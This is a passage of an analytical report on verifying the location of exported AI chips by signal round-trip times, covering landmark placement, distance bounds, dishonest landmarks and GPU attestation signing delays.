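Sheng and colleagues tested the system on 450 RIPE Atlas devices at known locations in the United States. They timed the devices first from 22 rented cloud servers, then from 37, including two in Canada and one in Mexico. Finally, they used 450 RIPE Atlas devices as landmarks.

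| Landmarks | Devices with uncertainty under 100 km | Devices with uncertainty under 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% | about 80% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% |
| 450 | about 45% | about 95% |

With 450 landmarks, the median uncertainty was a little over 100 km, but one device in 20 had an uncertainty of more than 1,000 km. Sheng and colleagues attribute large uncertainties to poor connections between a device and neighboring providers, and they think much of the improvement from adding landmarks came from the greater variety of providers.

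Calibration improved precision in the same test. With 450 landmarks, the curve brought about 95% of the devices under 1,000 km, compared with about 85% for the straight line of constraint-based geolocation and about 67% for plain fiber speed. At fiber speed, about a third of honest devices in one of the best-connected countries in the world could not be shown to be within 1,000 km of their true locations. Vacuum speed would do worse because it makes every radius 50% larger.

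In another test, 206 devices in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba claimed to be in the United States. All had an uncertainty above 1,000 km, so a 1,000 km threshold caught every false claim, but it also wrongly rejected about 5% of the honest devices. A 1,500 km threshold wrongly rejected 2% but caught only 90% of the false claims. With 22 landmarks, the 1,000 km threshold would have rejected 20% of the honest devices. GPUs would probably be wrongly rejected in batches, because thousands of chips in one data center share its connections.

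*BFT-PoLoc* specifies signed replies, but the RIPE Atlas devices in this accuracy test cannot run custom software, so they answered ordinary pings with unsigned replies. The test included no GPUs.

The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* relies on one other academic result, a median error under 100 km in Europe from Kohls and Diaz's VerLoc (2022), which used 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 nodes. This figure is similar to the American result but measures something different. Sheng and colleagues explain that VerLoc produces the most likely location and a confidence score, so its error is the distance from that best guess to the true location. Their own uncertainty is the distance to the farthest place the readings still allow, which is normally larger. VerLoc is also a system for nodes of decentralized networks, so its result does not cover a GPU that has to sign a challenge.

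*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, by Faruk Alpay and Taylan Alpay, describes a test closer to the hardware that matters. It placed a rented B200 server within 44 km of its claimed data center. An earlier attempt with ordinary pings was much less successful. It produced times for 30 of 48 vantage points, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The method accepted Reykjavik as a possible site for a server in Sofia. They needed other evidence to rule it out, including that the server's address belonged to a Bulgarian network. The paper reports that nine of 11 decoys were rejected, although its list has ten decoys and the true site.

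For the B200, the two researchers used RIPE Atlas probes around the world. The server did not respond to pings, so the probes timed connections to one of its open network ports. Of the 169 probes that got an answer, one reported an RTT under a millisecond although its registered position was far away. That is physically impossible, so the registered position was wrong. The researchers' fit looks for the position most probes agree on, and it discarded the bad reading. An enforcement system that only overlapped all the circles would need another way to catch this error, because one landmark with a wrong recorded position can keep an honest chip's circles from meeting.

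The 44 km figure is probably the distance between the B200's claimed site and a fitted position, not a limit on where the server could be. The smallest circle in that run had a radius of 79 km, based on an RTT of 0.79 milliseconds at fiber speed. At vacuum speed, the same RTT guarantees only that the B200 was within about 119 km of the probe. The result for a V100, an older Nvidia GPU, also looks like a distance to a fitted position. Its 167 probes placed it within 270 km of its declared site, but the circle from the nearest reliable probe had a radius of 298 km.

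The difference between the B200 and the V100 comes mostly from how close the nearest probe was. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes secure devices to enforce rules on AI chips, likewise states that such measurements are typically very imprecise but could be very precise with a landmark very close by.

The B200 test is good evidence of what timing over public networks can achieve when a server responds normally and its provider does not interfere. The probes timed only the host computer's port, and Alpay and Alpay linked the GPU to the host through a separate fingerprint of the chip. The decoys were also easy to rule out, at least in the Sofia run, which used distant cities such as Sydney, Tokyo and New York. Distinguishing Gdańsk from nearby Kaliningrad would be much harder.

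There is less public evidence of accuracy for systems that involve Nvidia's own software. Transformer's account of the H100 demonstration gives no error in kilometers. For Nvidia's monitoring service, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* relays a Reuters report that the location estimate is roughly as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. That standard is vague because those services rely largely on internet addresses and can identify the right country but the wrong city. Avellar rates timing as highly effective but "novel", meaning that export-control officials do not yet use it.

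These results may not apply in other regions. VerLoc's figure is for Europe and the *BFT-PoLoc* figures are for the United States, while many of the known smuggling routes run through Malaysia and Singapore. If an uncertainty of 1,000 km were achievable there too, it would be enough to rule out China for a chip in Kuala Lumpur, which is almost 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. It would not be enough for a chip in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. In Dubai it would rule out China, more than 2,000 km away, but not Iran, which is just across the Gulf. Networks in these places may be slower or less direct than American ones, and the only way to find out is to time GPUs in the data centers there.

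### Median error, worst case and guarantee

The 10 km at the bottom of the published range comes from a 2023 paper by Ma and colleagues, cited by IAPS, whose algorithm achieved a median error below 10 km with excellent landmark coverage. Half of the estimates had errors larger than the median, and you can't tell from the median how much larger. To guarantee that a GPU is within 10 km using a single circle, a landmark would need to receive a signed reply within 0.067 milliseconds. The landmark would have to be very close to the GPU, and the GPU would have to sign almost instantly.

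CAIS Action Fund's figure of 50 miles could likewise describe either a typical error or a limit guaranteed for every chip. It is plausible as a typical error, since VerLoc and the B200 test both had errors of about that size. It would be wrong as a guarantee. Even in the B200 test, which had 168 usable probes, the closest probe alone could not have guaranteed the chip's location to within 50 miles, assuming signals could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

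A verifier who has to avoid accusing honest owners needs to know about the slow replies too. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, give the clearest account of why. They simulated a design that would put a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU, so that the host computer would have no part in the exchange. The verifier has to set the reply deadline above nearly all honest replies, or honest chips will fail. The gap between the fastest honest reply and that deadline is slack, and a chip that is farther away could use it up without being noticed:

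hidden distance = 200 km per millisecond × (deadline − fastest honest reply) / 2

Each millisecond of slack therefore corresponds to about 100 km. On an ordinary 5G cell, with a deadline that 99.9% of honest replies would meet, the slack was 39.28 milliseconds, or more than 3,900 km. On a 5G service designed for short and steady delays, it was 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 km. The median RTT was almost useless for estimating distance. On the ordinary cell, adding 750 km of fiber, which light takes about 7.5 milliseconds to travel both ways, changed the median by less than one millisecond, because the timing depended mainly on when the cell let the chip transmit.

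These numbers come from simulations of a single device on an otherwise idle wireless cell. Data centers normally connect by cable, so the numbers don't directly apply to an H100 in Malaysia, but the reasoning still applies to any system that judges each reply separately. Keeping the shortest of 20 replies makes honest owners less likely to fail the check, because only the fastest reply has to meet the deadline. It doesn't remove the extra delay from a bad route, which affects every reply.

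The physical bound has no such slack, because it does not depend on what honest replies usually look like. But it fails to clear some honest chips. IAPS estimates that this could be more than half, though that would be too high if the estimate, like the Osaka example, rests on averages. Still, the American test also suggests the share is large. It used far more landmarks than the several dozen IAPS has in mind for the whole world, yet a third of the devices did not get a distance bound under 1,000 km, even at the more generous fiber speed.

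Calibration recovers many of these chips by assuming that a network will not carry traffic much faster than it has before. Sheng and colleagues' proof for their system relies on this assumption. It shows that a computer cannot be farther from its claimed site than the stated uncertainty, provided that the honest landmarks' curves never understate a distance. Their trouble with the servers beyond 2,000 km shows that a reasonable-looking curve can understate distances. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* calls for regular recalibration because networks change, but a new curve still describes only the connections that the landmarks have measured.

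The average RTT from the Osaka landmark was 9.33 milliseconds to Tokyo and about 48.5 to Shanghai. Based on these measurements, a verifier could set the deadline at 30 milliseconds. A chip in Tokyo would pass with about 20 milliseconds to spare, one in Shanghai would miss by about 18, and chips in much of Japan could pass even on mediocre connections. But at the speed of light in a vacuum, a reply that arrives after 30 milliseconds could have come from 4,500 km away. Shanghai would fail only because today's ordinary route to it is slow. A straight fiber between Osaka and Shanghai would have an RTT of less than 14 milliseconds, so a GPU in Shanghai could meet the deadline if a telecom company opened a more direct route or the chip's holder rented a private one.

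## Where the timing servers must stand

A deadline based on the vacuum speed of light would still hold if someone opened a faster route from Shanghai to Osaka, but many honest chips will miss it unless they are near a landmark. How near they must be depends on the landmark's distance from forbidden territory.

### The coverage rule

Let R be the distance from a landmark to the nearest point of forbidden territory. A reply rules that territory out only when its circle has a radius smaller than R, which means that

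RTT < 2R / signal speed

The right-hand side is the reply deadline. IAPS states the condition as a distance, calling a location "in-coverage" if the nearest restricted place is farther away than the chip could be, given its reply time. This is safe only if "location" means the landmark's location, not the chip's.

| Landmark | Forbidden place | Distance | Deadline at vacuum speed | Deadline at fiber speed |
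|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 0.7 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Dubai | Iranian mainland | 155 km | 1.0 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Taipei | Fujian | 175 km | 1.2 ms | 1.8 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 4.0 ms | 6.0 ms |
| Singapore | Hainan | 2,000 km | 13 ms | 20 ms |
| Dubai | Xinjiang | 2,250 km | 15 ms | 22.5 ms |

IAPS gives the Gdańsk and Seoul distances, and the Singapore distance is Grunewald's, rounded up. The others are approximate straight-line distances calculated from map coordinates. The fiber deadlines are safe only if no faster link, such as microwave or laser, connects the forbidden place to the landmark.

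Deadlines based on distances between cities are too long. Qingdao is 600 km from Seoul, but the tip of the Shandong peninsula is only about 380 km away, which cuts the vacuum deadline for ruling out China from 4 milliseconds to 2.5. The Russian border is about 65 km from Gdańsk, so the deadline for ruling out Russia from there is less than half a millisecond. North Korea begins less than 40 km from central Seoul, so the deadline for ruling it out is about a quarter of a millisecond.

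Some of the nearest forbidden territory is an unlikely site for a data center. Iran holds the island of Abu Musa, about 80 km from Dubai, and China holds reefs in the Spratly Islands, about 1,300 km from Singapore. Counting these places would cut the Dubai deadline for Iran to half a millisecond and the Singapore deadline for China to under 9 milliseconds. An agency could reasonably leave them out, as IAPS does with North Korea in its Tokyo example, but the guarantee would then cover only the territory the agency listed.

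### Moving the landmark to Tokyo

The Tokyo example has a smaller margin than it first appears. The 933 km circle that IAPS drew at fiber speed ends less than 30 km short of the Chinese border. China's nearest point to Osaka is about 960 km away, in Jilin province near the mouth of the Tumen River, and Shanghai is 400 km farther.

The reply took 9.33 milliseconds, so at the speed of light in a vacuum the chip could be anywhere within 1,400 km of the server, a circle that includes both Jilin and Shanghai. Ruling out all of China would require a reply within 6.4 milliseconds. Even taking the shortest of 20 readings would probably not have shortened the reply time by the 3 milliseconds needed to rule out Jilin.

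A landmark in Tokyo removes the problem. The nearest Chinese territory is about 1,080 km away, so the vacuum deadline is 7.2 milliseconds. A signal takes half a millisecond to reach a chip 50 km across the city and return through straight fiber. Even if the city's traffic were as slow for its distance as traffic between Tokyo and Osaka, the round trip would take about 1.2 milliseconds, leaving 6 for the host and GPU. If the owner resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, some 1,760 km from Tokyo, the reply would need at least 11.7 milliseconds even at the speed of light, so no private line could meet the deadline.

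The best place for a landmark is next to the chip, because moving it farther inland always delays an honest reply by more than it extends the deadline. For example, moving it 100 km away from the chip, directly inland from the border, lengthens the deadline by 0.67 milliseconds but adds 200 km to the honest round trip, which takes at least 1 millisecond in fiber and about 2.3 at the Tokyo–Osaka rate.

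The same arithmetic gives the greatest distance at which a landmark can still clear an honest chip. Let v be the straight-line distance that traffic covers in a millisecond, and p the processing time:

reach = v × (R / 300 − p / 2)

In perfectly straight fiber, v is 200 km per millisecond, and the reach is two thirds of R if processing takes no time. Real networks are slower. In *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*, Cho, Weinberg and colleagues (2024) used timings among 780 well-connected RIPE Atlas servers. The fastest pair had a v of 153 km per millisecond, for a reach of about half of R. Between Osaka and Tokyo, v is about 86 km per millisecond, and the reach is 29% of R.

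At that lower rate, a landmark in Singapore could clear chips within a radius of more than 550 km, which easily includes Kuala Lumpur. A landmark in Taipei could clear chips only within about 50 km, which does not reach the chip industry's center in Hsinchu. One millisecond of processing would cut the Taipei radius to about 7 km.

Adding landmarks cannot make up for slow processing. At vacuum light speed, each millisecond of processing delay adds 150 km to the radius of every circle, so a one-millisecond delay leaves everywhere within 150 km of the chip inside all the circles. Near a border, the delay inside the data center matters as much as where the landmarks are.

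### How many landmarks

In 2024 IAPS estimated from what it called initial investigations that a worldwide exclusion test would need several dozen landmarks at most. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only several each, because they are far from China and Russia. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, each landmark would cover a major city or a subregion. Regulators could reduce the number further by leaving out places unlikely to host large clusters of chips.

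The coverage rule supports this division. Sydney is more than 7,000 km from Hainan and the Chinese mainland, so even at the Tokyo–Osaka rate, a landmark there could show that chips 2,000 km away are in neither place. Two or three landmarks would cover Australia, but Taiwan would need one for almost every city with a data center. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends especially dense coverage near the borders between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas, and in countries that lawfully import many chips.

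That paper also cites much larger numbers, 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States, from studies that tried to locate devices. Locating a device is harder than ruling out a distant country, and neither number is an estimate of how many landmarks a continent needs.

The figure of 80 is per device. In *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021), the nodes of a network timed one another instead of relying on dedicated landmarks. Each node drew its own partners at random from the whole network, which had about 3,460 nodes running the software. Kohls and Diaz found that 40 to 80 partners per node gave the best balance between precision and effort. A system built this way needs thousands of participants, and its nodes could be anywhere.

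In their densest test, Sheng and colleagues used 450 RIPE Atlas devices, which were not part of their own network of 37 landmarks. For each check, the system used only the devices within 2,000 km of the claimed location.

Cho and colleagues studied the choice of landmarks directly. They wanted to check the claimed countries of 559 servers belonging to commercial VPN services, which relay customers' traffic so that it seems to come from elsewhere. Using all 780 RIPE Atlas servers for every check is slow, and so many simultaneous pings can look like an attack to the machine that receives them. The researchers therefore looked for smaller sets that gave the same verdicts as the full pool:

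- Fourteen landmarks picked at random agreed with the full pool on 90% of the verdicts.
- Fifty agreed on 95%, and about 180 on 97.5%.
- Random choice never reached full agreement without using the entire pool.
- Full agreement took 280 landmarks, 36% of the pool, when the researchers picked the first 100 at random and then added landmarks that were far apart and on networks run by different operators.

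The 90% figure makes small sets look better than they are, because a set too small to reject any claim would still agree with the pool on every claim the pool accepted.

These numbers do not apply to smuggled chips, because the test behind them uses timing in the opposite way from an exclusion test. It rejects a claimed country when a server answers some landmark faster than it could have from there, so an owner who delayed every reply would never fail it. An exclusion test requires a quick reply, so delay can only hurt the owner.

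The advice on where to put landmarks does carry over. Spreading them across cities and network operators worked better than spreading them across countries or continents, partly because one landmark per country leaves large countries almost empty. Cho and colleagues also conclude from earlier research that a few landmarks near the target help more than many distant ones. When a one-way trip takes longer than about 30 milliseconds, detours and queues usually affect the travel time more than distance does.

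The existing public servers are badly placed for export controls. Of the 780, 438 were in Europe and 122 in all of Asia. An agency that relied on them would have its best coverage in the region that chips smuggled to China are least likely to pass through.

### What the network would cost

The 2024 IAPS report estimated that the whole system would cost less than $1 million. A footnote lists prices per server, described as extremely tentative, of $1,500 to $3,000 for installation and $2,000 to $6,500 a year for data center fees and maintenance. At those prices, three dozen servers would cost between about $340,000 and $1.04 million over four years, so the report's total is plausible for a network of that size.

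IAPS's later estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks assumes about $25,000 a year for each, nearly four times the highest yearly price in the 2024 report. Security may account for some of the difference. The 2024 report recommends locked cages and servers that run only the timing software, but it is unclear whether its prices include them.

Avellar and Grunewald repeated the resulting total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in September 2026, and added less than $1 million for developing the firmware. They credit the 2024 report for these figures, but that report gives $1 million as the total cost and includes no yearly figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review published in April, still gives the original estimate of $1 million and several dozen servers. Both publications rely on IAPS's work, so neither is an independent check on it, and no one has yet published the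 actual cost of a working network.

The higher estimate is safer for a budget. A few dozen landmarks would leave most cities in the risky regions with a single server. A power failure at that server could stop all of a city's chips from passing the location check, and a takeover by a smuggler would be worse.

### Connections and operators

A landmark can be in the right city and still be badly placed on the network. For example, a Kuala Lumpur provider could reach one Singapore landmark only through Hong Kong. A landmark connected directly to that provider would get replies in a few milliseconds. IAPS recommends putting landmarks in data centers, with as few routers as possible between them and the chips.

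The unsigned paper suggests renting landmarks from cloud companies to save money. It also advises against data centers that send traffic over a private backbone, which can add delay, and recommends sites connected directly to the chip users' internet providers. Large cloud companies often run such backbones, so the cheapest servers to rent may not be the best connected.

Putting the landmark in the same building as the GPUs would remove nearly all the network delay, but the customer would have physical access to it and could move it abroad with the chips, and the replies would still arrive on time. A landmark in someone else's data center 20 km away adds at least 0.2 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters in Singapore, but in Gdańsk it takes up nearly half of the time limit for ruling out Russia.

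Landmarks should also be outside the forbidden countries. IAPS notes that servers in China would locate chips there more precisely, but Chinese agents could reach them easily. An exclusion test does not need servers there, because it only has to confirm that chips are in permitted places.

IAPS left open in 2024 whether chipmakers or an agency such as BIS should run the checks. Avellar and Grunewald would have chipmakers run the landmarks, while BIS would periodically ask exporters or owners to have their chips contact the nearest one. The monitoring software Nvidia was developing would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's own servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The unsigned paper suggests that network security companies could support the operation.

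The choice of operator matters because the landmark's own record is the only evidence of how long a reply took. The GPU signs the challenge, which proves that it replied, but it does not sign the elapsed time. An operator who recorded 3 milliseconds instead of 30 could make a chip in Shanghai pass the location check without touching the chip or its key. CSET's proposal for an independent operator would remove the chipmaker's conflict of interest, but an intruder who gained control of the server could still falsify the times.

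### When some landmarks lie

IAPS cites a 2021 study by Jiang and colleagues in which manipulating a third of the landmarks moved a device's estimated location by about 700 km. That is more than the distance from Seoul to Qingdao, but about a third of the distance from Singapore to Hainan.

The plain exclusion test clears a chip on one timely reply, so a single dishonest landmark can clear it falsely, whatever the others report. If up to f landmarks might be dishonest, a chip should pass only when at least f + 1 landmarks each receive a reply before their own deadline. At least one of those landmarks is then honest, and its timing alone is proof. Protecting against one dishonest landmark would require two landmarks within reach of every chip, and protecting against two would require three.

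Sheng and colleagues apply the same idea to each direction around the claimed site. Every landmark gives a limit on how far away the computer could be in that direction. If at most two of ten landmarks are dishonest, the system ignores the two smallest limits and uses the third. For example, if two dishonest landmarks give limits of 20 and 30 km to the east, and the smallest honest limit is 180 km, the system reports 180 km.

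The third-smallest limit holds regardless of which landmarks lied. At most two limits are false, so at least one of the three smallest comes from an honest landmark. The computer must be within that honest limit, and therefore within the third smallest, which is at least as large. The argument fails if someone corrupts a third landmark.

This protection makes the system wrongly reject more honest devices. If all ten landmarks are honest and their smallest limits are 180, 220 and 260 km, the system still ignores the first two and reports 260 km. A chip 200 km from a forbidden border would pass with the 180 km limit but fails with the 260 km one. In the American test with 450 landmarks, the system wrongly rejected about 5% of honest devices when it trusted every landmark. Sheng and colleagues report an error rate of 12% when it allowed for 2% of landmarks being dishonest, and higher rates at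 5% and 10%. Ignoring a 60-degree sector around the worst direction lowered the error rate by two to six percentage points, and doing so is acceptable if that sector contains only sea or friendly territory.

Kohls and Diaz report more tolerance of malicious nodes. In their simulations, an adversary had to control more than 20% of the nodes to harm honest nodes, and more than 30% to get false locations accepted.

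Neither percentage is much use for judging a network of a few dozen landmarks, because the number an attacker must control in one city matters more than the share it controls worldwide. Sheng and colleagues assume that dishonest landmarks are scattered at random, but a smuggling ring or an intelligence service would try to control the ones near its own chips. If three landmarks serve Kuala Lumpur, controlling two of them defeats a rule that requires two timely replies, even if every other landmark is honest.

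If the chip's owner picks the landmarks, as Avellar and Grunewald's procedure might allow, the owner can pick corrupted ones. Kohls and Diaz prevent this by deriving each node's partners from its public key and a fresh random number that the whole network generates, so no node can choose its own partners. A chip-checking system could do the same within each region, though the random selection would have to include enough nearby landmarks for chips at their claimed locations to pass.

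Dishonest landmarks can also corrupt calibration. A landmark that claims to be farther away than it is makes the network look too fast, which enlarges the circles and causes honest chips to fail. Sheng and colleagues discard the pairs with the highest ratio of distance to delay. This also removes some honest pairs with fast connections, which can make the resulting curve too tight, so they enlarge it by a correction factor, 1.2 in their example. A verifier who uses the vacuum speed of light has no calibration to corrupt, but still has to trust the landmarks' clocks and positions.

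Landmarks can check one another's positions. If someone moved the Singapore server to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, it could no longer answer a server in Kuala Lumpur within the usual few milliseconds. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports a single misplaced probe, which was detected in a similar way because its reading conflicted with 168 others. The check does not catch a landmark that stays in place, answers its neighbors correctly and gives false results only for selected chips. To catch that, the verifier needs a second landmark, run by someone else, that is close enough to time the same chips.

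## Whether Hopper and Blackwell chips can answer fast enough

A landmark next door to a GPU removes nearly all the network delay, but it still has to wait for the server to pass the challenge to the chip and for the chip to sign it. The distance formula counts that processing time as travel time, so a chip that signs slowly looks as though it could be far away. The only public timing of attestation on one of these chips appears to be for an H200. The whole procedure, including checks unrelated to location, took more than a second, long enough for light to circle the Earth eight times. A signature alone should be much faster, but nobody seems to have published how fast it is on the H100 or H200 (Hopper) or the B200 or GB200 (Blackwell).

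### From the network card to the signing key

Nvidia publishes little about how its chips sign. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together much of the H100's design by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing it with the company's patents. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an Nvidia white paper, describes the software around the chip. From these two accounts, a challenge takes roughly this route:

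1. The server's network card receives the challenge, and the operating system hands it to the program that runs the location check. On a rented server, the challenge may first pass through the software that divides the machine among customers.
2. The program calls Nvidia's management library, which passes the challenge to the driver, the software that controls the GPU.
3. The driver sends a request to the GPU over PCIe, the connection between the two. Most such requests go to the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small microcontroller that manages the rest of the chip.
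4. A security processor called SEC2 puts the challenge into a report and signs it.
5. The driver collects the signed report, and the program sends it to the landmark through the network card.

The evidence for SEC2's role is indirect. According to a 2023 conference talk, another microcontroller, the Foundation Security Processor, handles attestation, while Nvidia's patents assign the job to SEC2. Gu and colleagues think the job probably moved between the two as the design evolved. Although they say the choice doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip, it could affect speed.

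SEC2 is the only part of the chip that can read the device identity key, which Nvidia burns into fuses during manufacturing. The chip signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives at each reset from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The identity key certifies the attestation key.

The GPU cannot normally contact the landmark directly because it has no network connection. The network card is a separate device controlled by the host's operating system, and the GSP communicates only with Nvidia's driver, so the host's CPU has to relay the messages. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes that newer products with a CPU and GPU side by side limit how far apart the two can be. One such product is the GB200, which combines Blackwell GPUs with an Nvidia CPU.

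Moving a short message through a server takes very little time. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) timed how long a B200 server takes to submit one small job to the GPU. It took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential-computing mode, which encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPU. With eight GPUs in confidential mode, it took about 31 microseconds. At 150 km per millisecond, 31 microseconds would add less than 5 km to the radius of a landmark's circle.

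The host's network software is also fast enough. In the B200 test in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a reply took 0.79 milliseconds, including the network in both directions. But that reply did not involve the GPU, and submitting a job is a different operation from requesting a signature. Asad and Grunseid note that they did not measure attestation.

### A signature and an attestation report

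A landmark needs only a signature over its challenge from a key that Nvidia has certified. But Nvidia designed attestation to show customers that a GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware before they trust it with confidential data, so the H100 returns a report with 64 measurement records. Each record contains a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The report also identifies the firmware and driver versions, and the chip signs all of it together with the challenge.

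After receiving the report, the verifier still has several checks to make. Gu and colleagues describe a chain of five certificates that links the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of these certificates, downloads the expected measurements, and compares them with those in the report. In Nertney's workflow, Nvidia's remote attestation service does this work and returns a signed verdict.

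A landmark can do all of these checks after it stops its clock. It would have to issue the challenge itself, receive the report directly and stop its clock at that moment, because timing Nvidia's whole workflow would include trips to Nvidia's servers. It would also have to open any encrypted connection to the host before starting the clock, since that takes extra round trips.

The remaining delay is the time the GPU needs to make the report. This would be much longer if the chip rehashed every component for each request than if it copied stored hashes and signed them. The difference would not matter for a special command that signed only the challenge. Nertney describes the identity key as a 384-bit elliptic-curve key, and an ordinary server CPU can sign with such a key in about a millisecond or less. The GPU's security processor is a microcontroller, and its signing speed would depend largely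 on whether it has dedicated circuits for the arithmetic.

Nvidia has had little reason to make this step fast. It calls the attestation handshake "typically a one-time startup event" and points out that it adds no delay to later requests. A customer who attests a GPU once and then trains a model on it for a month won't notice a one-second delay.

### The times that researchers have published

The H200 figure comes from *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper about running confidential AI workloads on shared servers. Attestation took an average of 1.161 seconds over 100 runs on a server with an H200 and Intel processors, with a standard deviation of 0.031 seconds. In each timed run, a virtual machine collected signed evidence from both the Intel CPU and the GPU, sent it to a verifier program on the same server, and waited for the program to compare the evidence with a policy and return its decision.

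The whole procedure took 1.161 seconds on average, so the H200 can produce a report within about that time, but the GPU's share could be a small part of it. The total includes the CPU's evidence and the verifier's work, which are separate from the GPU's signature, and a landmark would not time the verification. The test also left out some steps. The usual software could not verify signatures from the pre-production Intel processors, and the verifier skipped H200 measurements it did not recognize. If a landmark timed the whole procedure anyway, the delay would add about 174,000 km to the distance limit, so the reply could not rule out any place on Earth.

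No comparable figure appears to be public for the B200 or GB200. Hopper results might not apply to them, even if someone published a complete set. Gu and colleagues found signs in Nvidia's driver that, starting with Blackwell, SEC2 has taken over some of the work of starting the chip. The GB200 also has a different CPU and a different CPU-GPU connection.

The method has been tried on the H100. Avellar and Grunewald write that a rudimentary version "has already been successfully prototyped," and CAIS Action Fund refers to working prototypes on H100 chips. Neither source includes the builder's name or a response time, so it is unclear whether the prototype timed a full report or something shorter, and whether its replies were fast enough to rule out any country. The fund does not attribute its 50-mile figure to the prototypes, so the figure is not evidence of how quickly they signed.

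The hardware fingerprint that Tee and Happel propose as a substitute for the key is even slower. One run on an H200 takes about 2.9 seconds, enough time for light to travel 435,000 km and back.

### What each millisecond costs

A processing time that would be negligible in Singapore can use up the whole deadline near a border. The table below shows how much of three deadlines is left after processing, for a chip right beside the landmark. At the vacuum speed of light, the deadlines are 0.7 milliseconds to rule out Kaliningrad from Gdańsk, 1.2 to rule out Fujian from Taipei, and 13 to rule out Hainan from Singapore.

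| Processing time | Added to the distance limit | Left for the network in Gdańsk | Left in Taipei | Left in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 15 km | 0.6 ms | 1.1 ms | 13 ms |
| 1 ms | 150 km | none | 0.2 ms | 12 ms |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | none | none | 3 ms |
| 100 ms | 15,000 km | none | none | none |
| 1,000 ms | 150,000 km | none | none | none |

A chip in Singapore could take 10 milliseconds to sign and still pass if the network added less than 3. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km away. If traffic from there were as slow for its distance as traffic between Tokyo and Osaka, the network would take about 7 of the 13 milliseconds allowed, leaving about 6 for the server and the GPU.

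In Gdańsk, even a GPU in the same building as the landmark would fail if its signature took a millisecond. To keep processing time from adding more than 32 km (20 miles) of uncertainty to a chip's position, there or anywhere else, the verifier would need to know that time to within about 0.2 milliseconds.

The missing measurements matter more in some places than in others. If a signature takes 2 milliseconds, the exclusion test should work in Malaysia, Singapore and most of Japan but will fail in Taipei. If it takes 50 milliseconds, the test would fail in all of these places.

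### Why variation matters more than the average

A slow chip can be much easier to locate than a fast one if its signing time is constant. Suppose one chip always takes exactly 100 milliseconds to sign and nobody can make it go faster. The landmark can subtract 100 milliseconds from every RTT without loosening the distance limit. If another chip takes anywhere from 5 to 25 milliseconds, the landmark can safely subtract only 5, so a reply that took the full 25 would add 20 milliseconds, or 3,000 km, to the limit.

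With subtraction, the distance formula becomes

distance ≤ 150 km per millisecond × (RTT − s)

where s is the shortest processing time that anyone could achieve with that chip. If the verifier sets s too high by one millisecond, the limit may be 150 km too short, and the chip could be outside the circle.

The H200 test suggests that variation could be a serious problem if landmarks timed full attestations. Its standard deviation of 31 milliseconds corresponds to about 4,700 km. Keeping the shortest of 20 readings would help, but if the times followed a normal distribution, that reading would still have a standard deviation of about 16 milliseconds, or 2,500 km. Much of this variation may come from the CPU and the verifier program, which a landmark would leave out, but nobody outside Nvidia can tell how much until someone times the GPU separately.

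Subtracting the average processing time of honest servers from each RTT would let an owner who can get signatures faster make a GPU appear closer than it is. For example, if honest GPUs near Singapore take 20 milliseconds to process a challenge, the landmark would subtract 20 from each RTT. An owner with a GPU in Hainan might find a way to get the same signature in 8 milliseconds. Over a straight fiber connection to Singapore, the round trip takes about 20 milliseconds, so the reply would arrive after about 28. The landmark would subtract 20 and record 8, which is within the 13-millisecond deadline. Without the subtraction, the reply would miss the deadline.

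Tee and Happel warn in their own proposal that a fingerprint with an inconsistent running time would let an owner hide a longer signal path in the timing noise, and that even a consistent one is unsafe if the owner can optimize the program or run the chip at a higher speed. If the fingerprint takes 2.9 seconds to run, a 1% speedup would hide more than 4,000 km.

Signing inside the GPU should be harder to speed up, because the chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The owner has more control over the rest of the path, since part of Nvidia's driver is open source and the owner chooses the CPU, the operating system and the program that relays the challenge. A server tuned only to answer challenges would probably be quicker than one busy training a model. The safest value of s is therefore zero, which counts all the processing time as travel time.

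The chip could also measure its own processing time and sign the result, so that the landmark would know how much to subtract. The measurement would cover only the time inside the GPU, and the landmark would have to trust the chip's clock. A clock that ran fast would overstate the processing time and make the chip look closer than it was. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia restricts some timing functions in confidential-computing mode to keep attackers from using them to infer secrets, and that one function can return negative durations. They used another clock on the chip instead. IAPS warns that precise timekeeping on the chip has its own security problems.

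### Timing a quick exchange and signing it afterward

A better solution is to take the signature out of the timed part. In *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993), the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum considered a verifier who wants to know that the holder of a secret key is nearby, when making a signature takes far longer than light needs to cover the distance. Their answer was to time a very simple exchange and have the key holder sign a record of it later. It works like this:

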